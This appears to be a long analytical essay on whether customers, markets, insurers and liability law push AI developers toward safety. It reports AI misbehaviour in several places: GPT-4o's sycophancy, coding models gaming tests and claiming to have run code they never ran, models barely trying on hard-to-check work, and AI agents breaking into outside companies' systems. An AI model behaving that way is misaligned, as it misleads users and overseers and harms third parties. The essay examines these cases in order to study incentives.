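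Her other example is a developer who can deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that endangers humanity, and values humanity's future at less than ten times their own career. To the developer, the risk is therefore equivalent to losing less than a tenth of a career. Stopping the project would hurt their career more than that, so they go ahead. For humanity as a whole, a 1% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

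Shah and Salamon argued that developers have every reason to prevent extinction because they would die with everyone else. The developer in Grace's example would die too, but considers only their own loss, and faces only a 1% chance of it. Grace's argument depends on the risk being that low. At the 10% risk that Aschenbrenner imagined, the same developer's expected loss would be worth nearly a whole career, and they might well stop. Self-interest therefore protects better against large and immediate dangers than against small or distant ones.

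Grace gives four reasons to think that people will often accept such risks. The harm may come decades after the decision. People commonly care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now, and many say that humanity's long-run survival doesn't matter to them for its own sake. An AI system can also serve its users' short-term goals well while harming society in the long run. For example, a system that mines coal very aggressively could benefit a mining company for years before it endangered everyone, including the company. Finally, people may expect others to use the dangerous system whatever they do, in which case they would give something up by holding back but prevent very little harm.

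Bengio and colleagues describe a similar failure with harms that are already happening. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a person, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and the price of the product does not make the user or the developer pay for it. Responsibility is also hard to assign when one company trains a model, another builds an application on it and a third deploys that application.

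### Markets, liability and regulation

Besides customers, Askell and colleagues discuss two other sources of incentive, liability law and regulation by governments or by the industry itself. These can in principle do what customers cannot. A court can make a company pay for injuring a pedestrian, and a regulator can employ experts to judge a product that its buyers don't understand. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from being early to market, have not drastically reduced safety. Over time, the law, regulators and customers have together made companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

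They doubted that the same incentives were strong enough for AI, for five reasons:

- Customers can't assess the safety of a complex neural network, so they can't adjust what they pay for it.
- Developers and regulators may not be able to assess it either. A developer may be overconfident, and a regulator may be too strict or too lenient.
- Much of the harm falls on third parties. Some of it, such as a loss of trust in online information, is too diffuse to charge to any one company, and future generations cannot sue or boycott anyone.
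- Good regulation requires a detailed understanding of the technology. Companies can move to another country, and automated systems can do damage before anyone reacts, as trading algorithms have done in sudden stock market crashes.
- Progress might come in a leap. A company whose system was years ahead of all others could profit by undermining its competitors or seizing resources, and would have much less need to please customers.

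The leap is the most speculative of these, and Askell and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Opacity is a more basic problem because it weakens the incentives from customers, regulators and courts all at once. A regulator needs to know how dangerous a system is to set a sensible rule, and a court may need to know why the system failed in order to assign fault. We therefore can't count on regulators and courts to catch what customers miss, as we could if each failed for unrelated reasons.

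Some of their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that companies care only about profit, though they believe the people who run and staff companies also care about not hurting anyone. They also assume that being first is an advantage, which is not always true and matters mainly for races between developers.

### One AI provider and several client firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives how much safety incentives produce in a simple market. One provider offers an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If an accident happens, such as the chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the firm loses reputation or pays a penalty. In the basic version, the provider bears no direct cost.

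The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally decides how much to produce. Everybody maximises profit and anticipates what the others will do later.

Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data it uses. If *x* is the total amount used for a firm's version of the model, accidents add *b*/*x*<sup>*β*</sup> to the cost of each unit the firm sells. The number *b* reflects how much accidents cost the firm, and *β* how quickly they become rarer as the data grows. This formula follows research on how AI models' errors decline with more data. The total *x* is the sum of *k* units of data from the firm and a contribution from the provider. The provider's data is less specific to the firm's business, so *n* units of it count as only *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>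 units of the firm's own, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is one half, the provider needs 144 units to match 12 of the firm's.

Two more quantities determine what the firm does. *A* is how much profit it loses when its cost per unit rises, and *λ* is the price of a unit of data. Accidents then cost the firm about *Ab*/*x*<sup>*β*</sup> in profit. A little more data reduces this loss at the rate *βAb*/*x*<sup>*β*+1</sup>, and the firm keeps adding data until that saving no longer exceeds *λ*. Setting the two equal gives the firm's target:

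*k*<sub>m</sub> = (*βbA*/*λ*)<sup>1/(1+*β*)</sup>

As an illustration, let *β* = 1, *b* = 0.04, *A* = 100 and *λ* = 0.01. These values mean that with one unit of data, accidents add 4 cents to the cost of each item sold. Each extra cent of that cost reduces the firm's profit by $1 million, and a unit of data costs $10,000. The target is then √(0.04 × 100/0.01) = √400 = 20 units. The table shows why the firm stops there if it has to pay for all the data itself.

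| Units of safety data | Loss from accidents | Cost of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 40 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

If a firm wants 20 units of safety work in total and its provider has already supplied the equivalent of 12, the firm adds 8. If the provider then raises its contribution to 15, the firm cuts its own to 5 and the total stays at 20. The provider's extra work therefore saves its clients money without making their systems safer, until the provider alone supplies more than the clients' target.

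Higher penalties improve safety, but less than proportionally. Doubling *b* raises the target only to about 28, which makes accidents roughly 29% rarer, and doubling the target would require quadrupling *b*. If only a quarter of accidents ever cost the firm anything, because the rest go unnoticed or can't be traced to it, *b* is effectively 0.01 and the target falls to 10.

Externalities lead the firm to choose too little safety. Suppose that accidents do three times as much harm to outsiders as to the firm. The total harm is then four times what the firm counts. The desirable level of safety is 40 units, but the firm still chooses 20, so accidents are twice as common as they should be. This assumes that safety training reduces harm to outsiders in the same way as harm to the firm, and that nothing else changes. Tsoy shows that counting harm to consumers doesn't always raise the best level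 of safety investment. Some harm may remain however much the firm trains the model, and because a safer model is cheaper to use, firms sell more and cause more of that remaining harm.

### Why the provider may do too little and its clients too much

The provider may underinvest in safety because it gets only part of the benefit. For example, a safety improvement that would cost the provider $1 million and save each of ten client firms $150,000 is worth making, because the firms would save $1.5 million in total. But the provider has to pay for it before negotiating the fees. If the firms have as much bargaining power as the provider, they keep half of the saving, and the provider recovers only $750,000, so it will not make the improvement. The firms would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for what the others gain.

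With twenty such clients, the provider would recover $1.5 million and go ahead. A provider with a great many clients may do so much safety work that the clients do none themselves. But as long as clients still do some, the provider always invests less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Charging per unit of use rather than by subscription makes clients use the model less, so the provider earns less and invests less in safety.

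The client firms, by contrast, tend to be more careful than is best for the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry, because its rivals lose them. In the numerical example above, where each firm aims for 20 units, industry profit would be highest at about 13 if there were five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). If one also counts what customers gain from lower prices, the best level is about 21, slightly above what the firms aim for. That figure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

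More competition does not always mean more safety. Adding competitors also reduces each firm's sales, and with them the profit it would lose from accidents, so each firm's safety target falls. A provider may invest more when it has more clients, but this raises the total only when there are enough clients.

Tsoy also considers government policies. In the numerical example, a required minimum of 15 units would change nothing because the firms already aim for 20. A minimum of 30 would raise safety but reduce profits, and a very strict one could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider would not change safety, because the provider would charge higher fees. These results assume that enforcement is perfect and that safety training never makes the model less useful, so the only safety tax is the cost of data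 and training.

Tsoy leaves catastrophic risk out of the model. The formula describes accidents that are frequent enough for a firm to learn how often they happen, small enough for it to pay for, and steadily rarer as the training data grows. A disaster that kills millions of people meets none of these conditions. A firm can't be made to pay more than it has, so once the damage exceeds that amount, a worse disaster gives it no stronger reason to be careful. And if a misaligned model behaves well until it can do great damage, the firm will have had no accidents to learn from, and its estimate of *b* will be close to zero.

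## What customers do when an AI system is opaque or misbehaves

What customers buy is stronger evidence of what they want than what they say in surveys, because people can say they would refuse an unexplained AI system without having to give it up. But hardly anyone sells the same AI system with and without an explanation, so researchers have to rely mostly on surveys and experiments to study how much customers value explanations.

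### Accuracy against explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 American and British participants. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that AI be explainable in each of twenty uses, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 for reviewing parole cases and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples in both countries gave similar answers. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the system allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. They also wanted explanations at every level of accuracy tested, from 60% to 90%.

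The researchers then asked people to trade explanation against accuracy. They gave 112 people, and later another 1,344, a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable system at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. On average, people moved it towards accuracy. They moved it slightly further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same situations in which other participants had said explanation mattered most. But the average preference for accuracy was modest, at about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers, which is perhaps surprising because the system at the explainable end was useless.

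Two British citizens' juries had much longer to think about the question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days in February 2019 hearing expert witnesses and debating. They then voted on which of three systems should make a decision. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system.

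| Decision | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | Almost no explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group in Coventry said of the kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." In the other two cases, jurors thought an explanation could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias in the system. They seem to have valued explanations that someone could act on. But the juries were small and didn't always agree. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three.

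Later research on medical AI mostly agrees that performance comes first. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between hypothetical systems. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses the studies covered. But *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites dermatology surveys in which explainability had a weight of 26.6% in patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy only 20.6%. About 42% of the patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached a decision. The method may account for part of the difference, because the weight accuracy gets depends on how widely the options differ in accuracy.

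The most recent experiment on explanation concerned hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two systems that might screen their applications. The researchers varied the systems' features at random and calculated how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a system:

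| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

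Job seekers thus valued an explanation less than half as much as the improvement in accuracy. They valued it about the same whether the system made few mistakes or many. If they wanted explanations mainly to catch errors, they should have valued them more when the system made more errors. Wang and colleagues think job seekers may partly value fair procedure for its own sake. A developer could satisfy that wish with a polite and plausible explanation, even one that doesn't match what the model computed.

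In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between visits in which an AI system would diagnose a rash. The study tested several things that might reassure a patient, though not explanation. Respondents were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system better than a specialist than one worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points, and approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines and devices regulator, added 11.1. Respondents liked systems trained on representative data, but they treated a system trained mostly on data from wealthy white men no worse than one whose training data was undisclosed. Perhaps they assumed the worst about the undisclosed data, as the theory of unravelling says buyers should,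 or perhaps they did not care about that particular bias.

In all of these choice experiments, the researchers told participants how accurate each system was. This is a serious limitation when applying the results to frontier models, because the buyer of an opaque system has only test scores to go by. A patient who accepts an unexplained diagnosis from a system that is reliably better than a specialist hasn't agreed to use one whose reliability nobody can establish. Still, the experiments suggest that a buyer who believes a good performance figure will seldom insist on an explanation as well.

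### When explanations change what people do

Explanations can make users more confident without making their work faster. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who used AI to find arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. Participants rated their confidence at 9.1 when the AI explained its findings and 7.8 when it didn't. They also found explained findings easier to check, but the phases with explanations took about twice as long on average. A buyer who wants careful checking might accept the extra time, but one who wants to process more patients might not.

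*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) found no sign that explaining an AI system made people more willing to share their data. Average willingness was 6.02 for an opaque system and 5.82 for a transparent one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The participants were responding to a scenario, so this study too measured intentions rather than behavior.

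Hiring is a better case for comparing opinion with behaviour, because employers already use AI for it on a large scale. According to surveys that Wang and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of Americans said in 2023 that they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. But the share of American organisations using AI for human resources tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Employers seem to be adopting it even though they know automated screening is imperfect. In a 2021 survey of American, British and German executives, 88% agreed that qualified candidates lose out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly.

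Employers choose the AI systems that screen job applications, but rejected applicants bear much of the harm from the systems' mistakes. Employers also lose out when a system rejects a good candidate, though they may never find out. Applicants could refuse to apply, but this is hard for someone who needs a job, and many won't know that an AI system will read their application.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

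In April 2025, customers made OpenAI withdraw a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days. The new version flattered its users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the flattery and says the model also supported delusions.

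OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. No court or regulator had to step in. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so users were bound to soon notice a fault that appeared in ordinary conversations.

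But customers had also helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it decided to release the version based on the users' response.

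It later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. Part of the remedy was therefore to give less weight to what customers appeared to want. Users in the trial may have enjoyed each answer but been worse off after weeks of such answers, and a short trial could hardly reveal that.

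Some customers then pushed in the opposite direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who missed the older model's warmth demanded it back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The restored model was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, but OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for its predecessor. A company that simply does what its users ask may therefore make its model less safe at some times and safer at others.

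### Coding models that cheated

Flattery bothered people who only wanted a conversation, while programmers complained in 2025 about cheating by some of the best coding models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned a test's expected answers without solving the underlying problem. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code that it had not run.

Both developers reduced the problem in their next models. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was deceptive in 2.1% of its answers that used reasoning, down from 4.8% for o3, in a sample resembling real ChatGPT conversations.

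Meanwhile, customers kept buying. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February, so much of this growth happened while customers were complaining about its cheating. Revenue might have grown faster if the model had been honest, and Anthropic may have fixed the problem because it expected to lose customers. But customers evidently found a more capable model worth paying for even though it cheated. A programmer can often catch the cheating by reading the code, and may save time even after throwing some of it away.

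These cases changed the minds of two people who had been arguing about customer pressure on the forum LessWrong. The argument began in the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a post by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar on whether Western countries should concentrate the development of advanced AI in a single project. Either Davidson or Hadshar suggested that a developer able to prove its AI aligned would gain an economic advantage. A commenter doubted it, pointing out that labels for environmentally or socially responsible products change people's shopping only a little, and that hardly any customers seemed to care when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. The commenter added that perhaps fewer than 500 people could check a technical proof of alignment.

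The post's author replied that this comparison was unfair, because an aligned AI benefits the customer personally, while a responsibly made product mostly benefits others. The author thought that customers had no selfish reason to care yet but might later, and that they wouldn't need to understand the proof if they trusted a government institute or regulator to check it.

After o3 and the GPT-4o rollback, the commenter returned to the discussion and now thought it somewhat more likely that companies would release misaligned models and that customers would "complain but use them anyway". The commenter admitted to having switched to the more capable lying models too. The commenter still expected companies to reduce everyday lying, and thought that this and the rollback might make them look responsive to customers. The author agreed with the change of view, but doubted that a government-led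 project would do much better by default.

They also discussed models that behave well in everyday use but are misaligned. The commenter thought customers would have no more reason to care about this than they do about responsible products. Someone replied that if researchers had already caught AI systems carrying out plans to steal in the laboratory, customers might still fear that an AI would, on rare occasions, steal from them. In that case, the demand for safety would depend on whether customers believe experimental evidence of faults they have never seen.

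Some evidence suggests that developers have mainly fixed what customers can check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seem misaligned in practice, although Anthropic's own reports suggest the opposite. It also reports that models barely seem to try on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. This is one researcher's experience, but it is what one would expect of a credence good, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it.

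### What holds companies back

Companies that buy AI have more to lose than people who use it at home, and many are cautious. Security is the worry they mention most. TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments* called it the biggest obstacle to moving AI from trials to regular use, based on a February 2026 industry meeting and a survey report from the same week. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, said people will never use systems they don't trust. Altman said nobody had a great answer for how to balance security and data access against usefulness.

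None of the executives quoted there complained that AI systems can't be explained. This suggests that most buyers have more immediate concerns, though it doesn't refute Amodei's claim about financial and safety-critical businesses. But most of the speakers were sellers. Cisco, for example, sells security products, so it has an interest in saying that customers need security before they can use AI.

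A survey report by the security firm Black Duck, which assessed 111 organisations, found a 12% rise in the number of teams that rank risks to decide where AI-written code may go. Custom rules for catching flaws in such code rose by 10%. These organisations were restricting AI rather than refusing it. Such restrictions could limit the damage from a misaligned model as well as from a hacker, because an agent that can't reach the payroll system can't tamper with it, whatever it is trying to do. But they also give the developer less reason to change the model, because customers have dealt with the risk themselves.

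Many other businesses seem to have bought AI without making sure they could stop it. TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea* reports a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers. In the survey, 59% of respondents did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system in a crisis, and only 21% felt confident of doing so within 30 minutes. 42% said they could explain an AI failure to their leadership or to regulators, and 20% did not know who would be responsible for one. One in three organisations did not require staff to disclose their use of AI at work.

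Some respondents may not have known about arrangements a colleague had made, and ISACA has an interest in concluding that companies need more trained specialists. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses refuse systems they can't control. Many buyers seem to think about explanation and control only after the purchase, if at all.

Overall use has kept growing. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Businesses that don't use AI may have practical reasons unrelated to its opacity or misbehaviour. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported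 any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told the Cisco meeting that many companies had begun trials without first deciding what would count as success.

### Cheap Chinese models

Customers do not seem willing to pay much more for a carefully tested model. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs' examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

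The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The companies may see security differently. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to the developer, which can ease the concern about data access that Altman described. But the business then has to do its own monitoring, and, as with LLaMA, nobody can withdraw the model.

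These companies may still care about safety. A model that sorts customer messages needs much less testing than an agent with access to a company's bank account, and the buyer may have tested the model thoroughly for that one task. But their choice shows that an American developer can't count on recovering the cost of extra safety work by charging more.

### Complaining and leaving

No published figures show that any AI developer lost a large share of its customers because of a safety failure. This remains true after the 2026 tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies' systems. The victims were not the developers' customers, and a customer who wanted to switch would have found similar problems at the main competitors.

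Such figures would also be hard to find if they existed. Companies seldom announce why they cancel a software contract, and in a market growing this fast, new customers can easily outnumber those who leave. A customer may keep its contract but move its most sensitive work elsewhere, which would not show up as a cancellation.

Customers can also have an effect without leaving. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after about three days, before most users had much reason to look for another chatbot. Bad publicity and the possibility of losing users may have been enough. But complaints could work that quickly only because the fault was easy to recognise and the previous version was still available. If customers discovered a dangerous tendency that every competing model shared, they could not go back to a safer version or threaten to switch to a better supplier.

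## Insurers and courts

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not punish the company by withdrawing its business. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to this when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the case in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But a victim without a contract can still sue, and liability law can make a company bear the cost of harm it does to strangers.

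Suppose a company's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 million of damage to outsiders. If the company would have to pay for the damage, its expected cost is $200,000 a year, so monitoring that halves the risk is worth up to $100,000 a year. An insurer will cover the risk for a premium of somewhat more than $200,000. It can charge less if the company monitors the agent, require monitoring, or refuse to sell. Insurers of steam boilers, buildings and cars have all used these methods to make their customers more careful.

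### Excluding AI from business policies

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). The newspaper wrote that the insurers regarded the technology as "unpredictable and opaque" (Marketing AI Institute, *The Safety Net Is Shrinking*). Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose its cover merely because the person suing it mentioned AI.

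Many other insurers have followed, mostly with standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy language for much of the American market. Its broadest exclusion, available since January 2026, removes injury, property damage and offences such as defamation from a general liability policy if they arise from generative AI. Rosanes (2026) points out in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Rosanes also reports 4,078 state filings of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier, of which 2,369 were in force. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and ISO is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

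Once in force, these filings allow insurers to add the exclusion but don't oblige them to. AIG, for example, adopts ISO's forms automatically but has said it has no current plans to use the AI exclusion. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Courts may also limit the exclusions, because they read ambiguous wording against the insurer, as National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* notes. The option to exclude AI is widespread, but nobody has published how many businesses have lost cover.

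Much of what insurers call opacity concerns their customers rather than the models. In a 2025 survey, the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI and collected little information about it. They could learn a lot by asking. They may not need an explanation of the model either. Life insurers set sensible premiums long before doctors could explain most deaths, because they had records of many, mostly independent deaths.

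Insurers have few records of losses from AI, and those losses may not be independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. But if all the clients use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but an insurer with $1 billion in reserves would survive only if the losses were independent. Explaining the model could help if it showed which faults the clients share.

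AI developers have kept operating without as much insurance as they want, although CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said of cover on the scale these companies want that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks but faces claims for billions, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

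AI developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A customer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a fault can recover at most $60,000. Insurance exclusions are therefore most likely to hurt small businesses that use AI, because they can neither negotiate better terms nor absorb a large loss. Some may use less AI, but others will use it uninsured, perhaps without realizing it.

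### Cover in return for an audit

A few insurers sell the AI cover that others are removing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, insures companies for up to $50 million if their AI agents meet a safety and reliability standard called AIUC-1. Outside evaluators retest the agents every quarter. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay out if a model misses a target agreed with the customer, such as an error rate. Both insurers rely on tests of what the AI does, so neither needs to explain how it works.

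An insurer loses money if it trusts a bad AI system, which is close to the incentive that people who expect a demand for safety have in mind. But an insurer that has sold $50 million of cover loses the same amount whether the accident costs $50 million or $5 trillion, so it has good reason to test for common, moderately expensive failures and much less reason to look for a rare catastrophic one.

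Insurers treated hacking the same way, first excluding it and later selling specialised policies. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, both scholars of insurance law, expect AI insurance to develop as successfully and consider the current worries exaggerated or unwarranted. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are less impressed by the record of cyber insurance. They found that it did little to make customers more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have financed more attacks by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

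A CSIS report proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers can rely on their findings. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the report. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the verifiers would need a government licence, and that an insurer relying on them would still have its own money at stake.

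### Proving fault and cause

Insurers pay only when their customers owe damages. Under ordinary negligence law, a company owes damages only if the victim shows that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his research, that the victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Current American law doesn't count a decision not to build the system as such a precaution.

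If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, logs may show that the agent did it. But to show that two more months of testing would have prevented the deletion, an expert has to know roughly what caused it and whether a test would have triggered the same behaviour. If the developer doesn't know either, it can truthfully say that it tested the agent as thoroughly as anybody does.

A company may be found negligent even if it followed industry custom. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was customary. In 1932 a court held a tugboat company at fault because its boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Negligence also depends on what people at the company knew and did, which their emails and test reports can reveal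 even if nobody can explain the model. For example, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release. Kierans and colleagues see AI companies' secrecy as a large part of the problem. A court can order a company to hand over its files, but searching them is expensive.

Strict liability, another way around the difficulty, means that a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could extend it to training and deploying AI systems that nobody can predict or control. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI for both negligence and strict liability for a defective product, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Strict liability could spare them from proving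 that OpenAI was careless, but like other plaintiffs they would still have to prove causation, in their case that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

### Harm larger than the company

Even if victims could prove everything, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $400 billion has a system with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. But the developer can lose at most $400 billion, so its own expected loss is only $4 billion.

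| | Everyone together | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $50 billion | $4 billion |
| Value of halving the risk | $25 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss if the damage would be $10 trillion | $100 billion | $4 billion |

Lawyers call a party in this position judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and therefore takes too little care and too many risks. The developer in the example would refuse to spend $10 billion on removing the danger, even though the benefit to society would exceed the cost. It would also go ahead with a project that earned it $10 billion, because it expects to lose only $4 billion.

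The developer also wouldn't choose to insure the whole risk. A fair premium for $5 trillion of cover would be $50 billion, and $46 billion of that would pay for damage that the developer could never have paid for anyway. A larger company has more to lose, but still less than the damage it could cause. Anthropic's planned stock market flotation could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. At that value, a 1% risk of ruin would cost its owners an expected $14 billion. They might face much the same loss without any liability law, because governments would probably shut down a company that had caused such a disaster.

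Shavell also found that a judgment-proof company has a stronger incentive to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose reasonable care would halve the developer's risk. Under strict liability, this reduces its expected payments by $2 billion, because it still has to pay if the disaster happens. Under negligence, it saves the full $4 billion, because a careful developer owes nothing. If that care cost $3 billion, the developer would pay for it only under negligence. But this works only if a court can tell whether the developer took reasonable care, and opacity makes that difficult. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but gives companies that couldn't pay in full less reason to be careful.

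### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

One remedy is to forbid companies to operate without insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. They can lose only that $100,000, so their expected loss is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. An insurer that can observe how careful its customer is will also charge less for taking care. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected losses without insurance.

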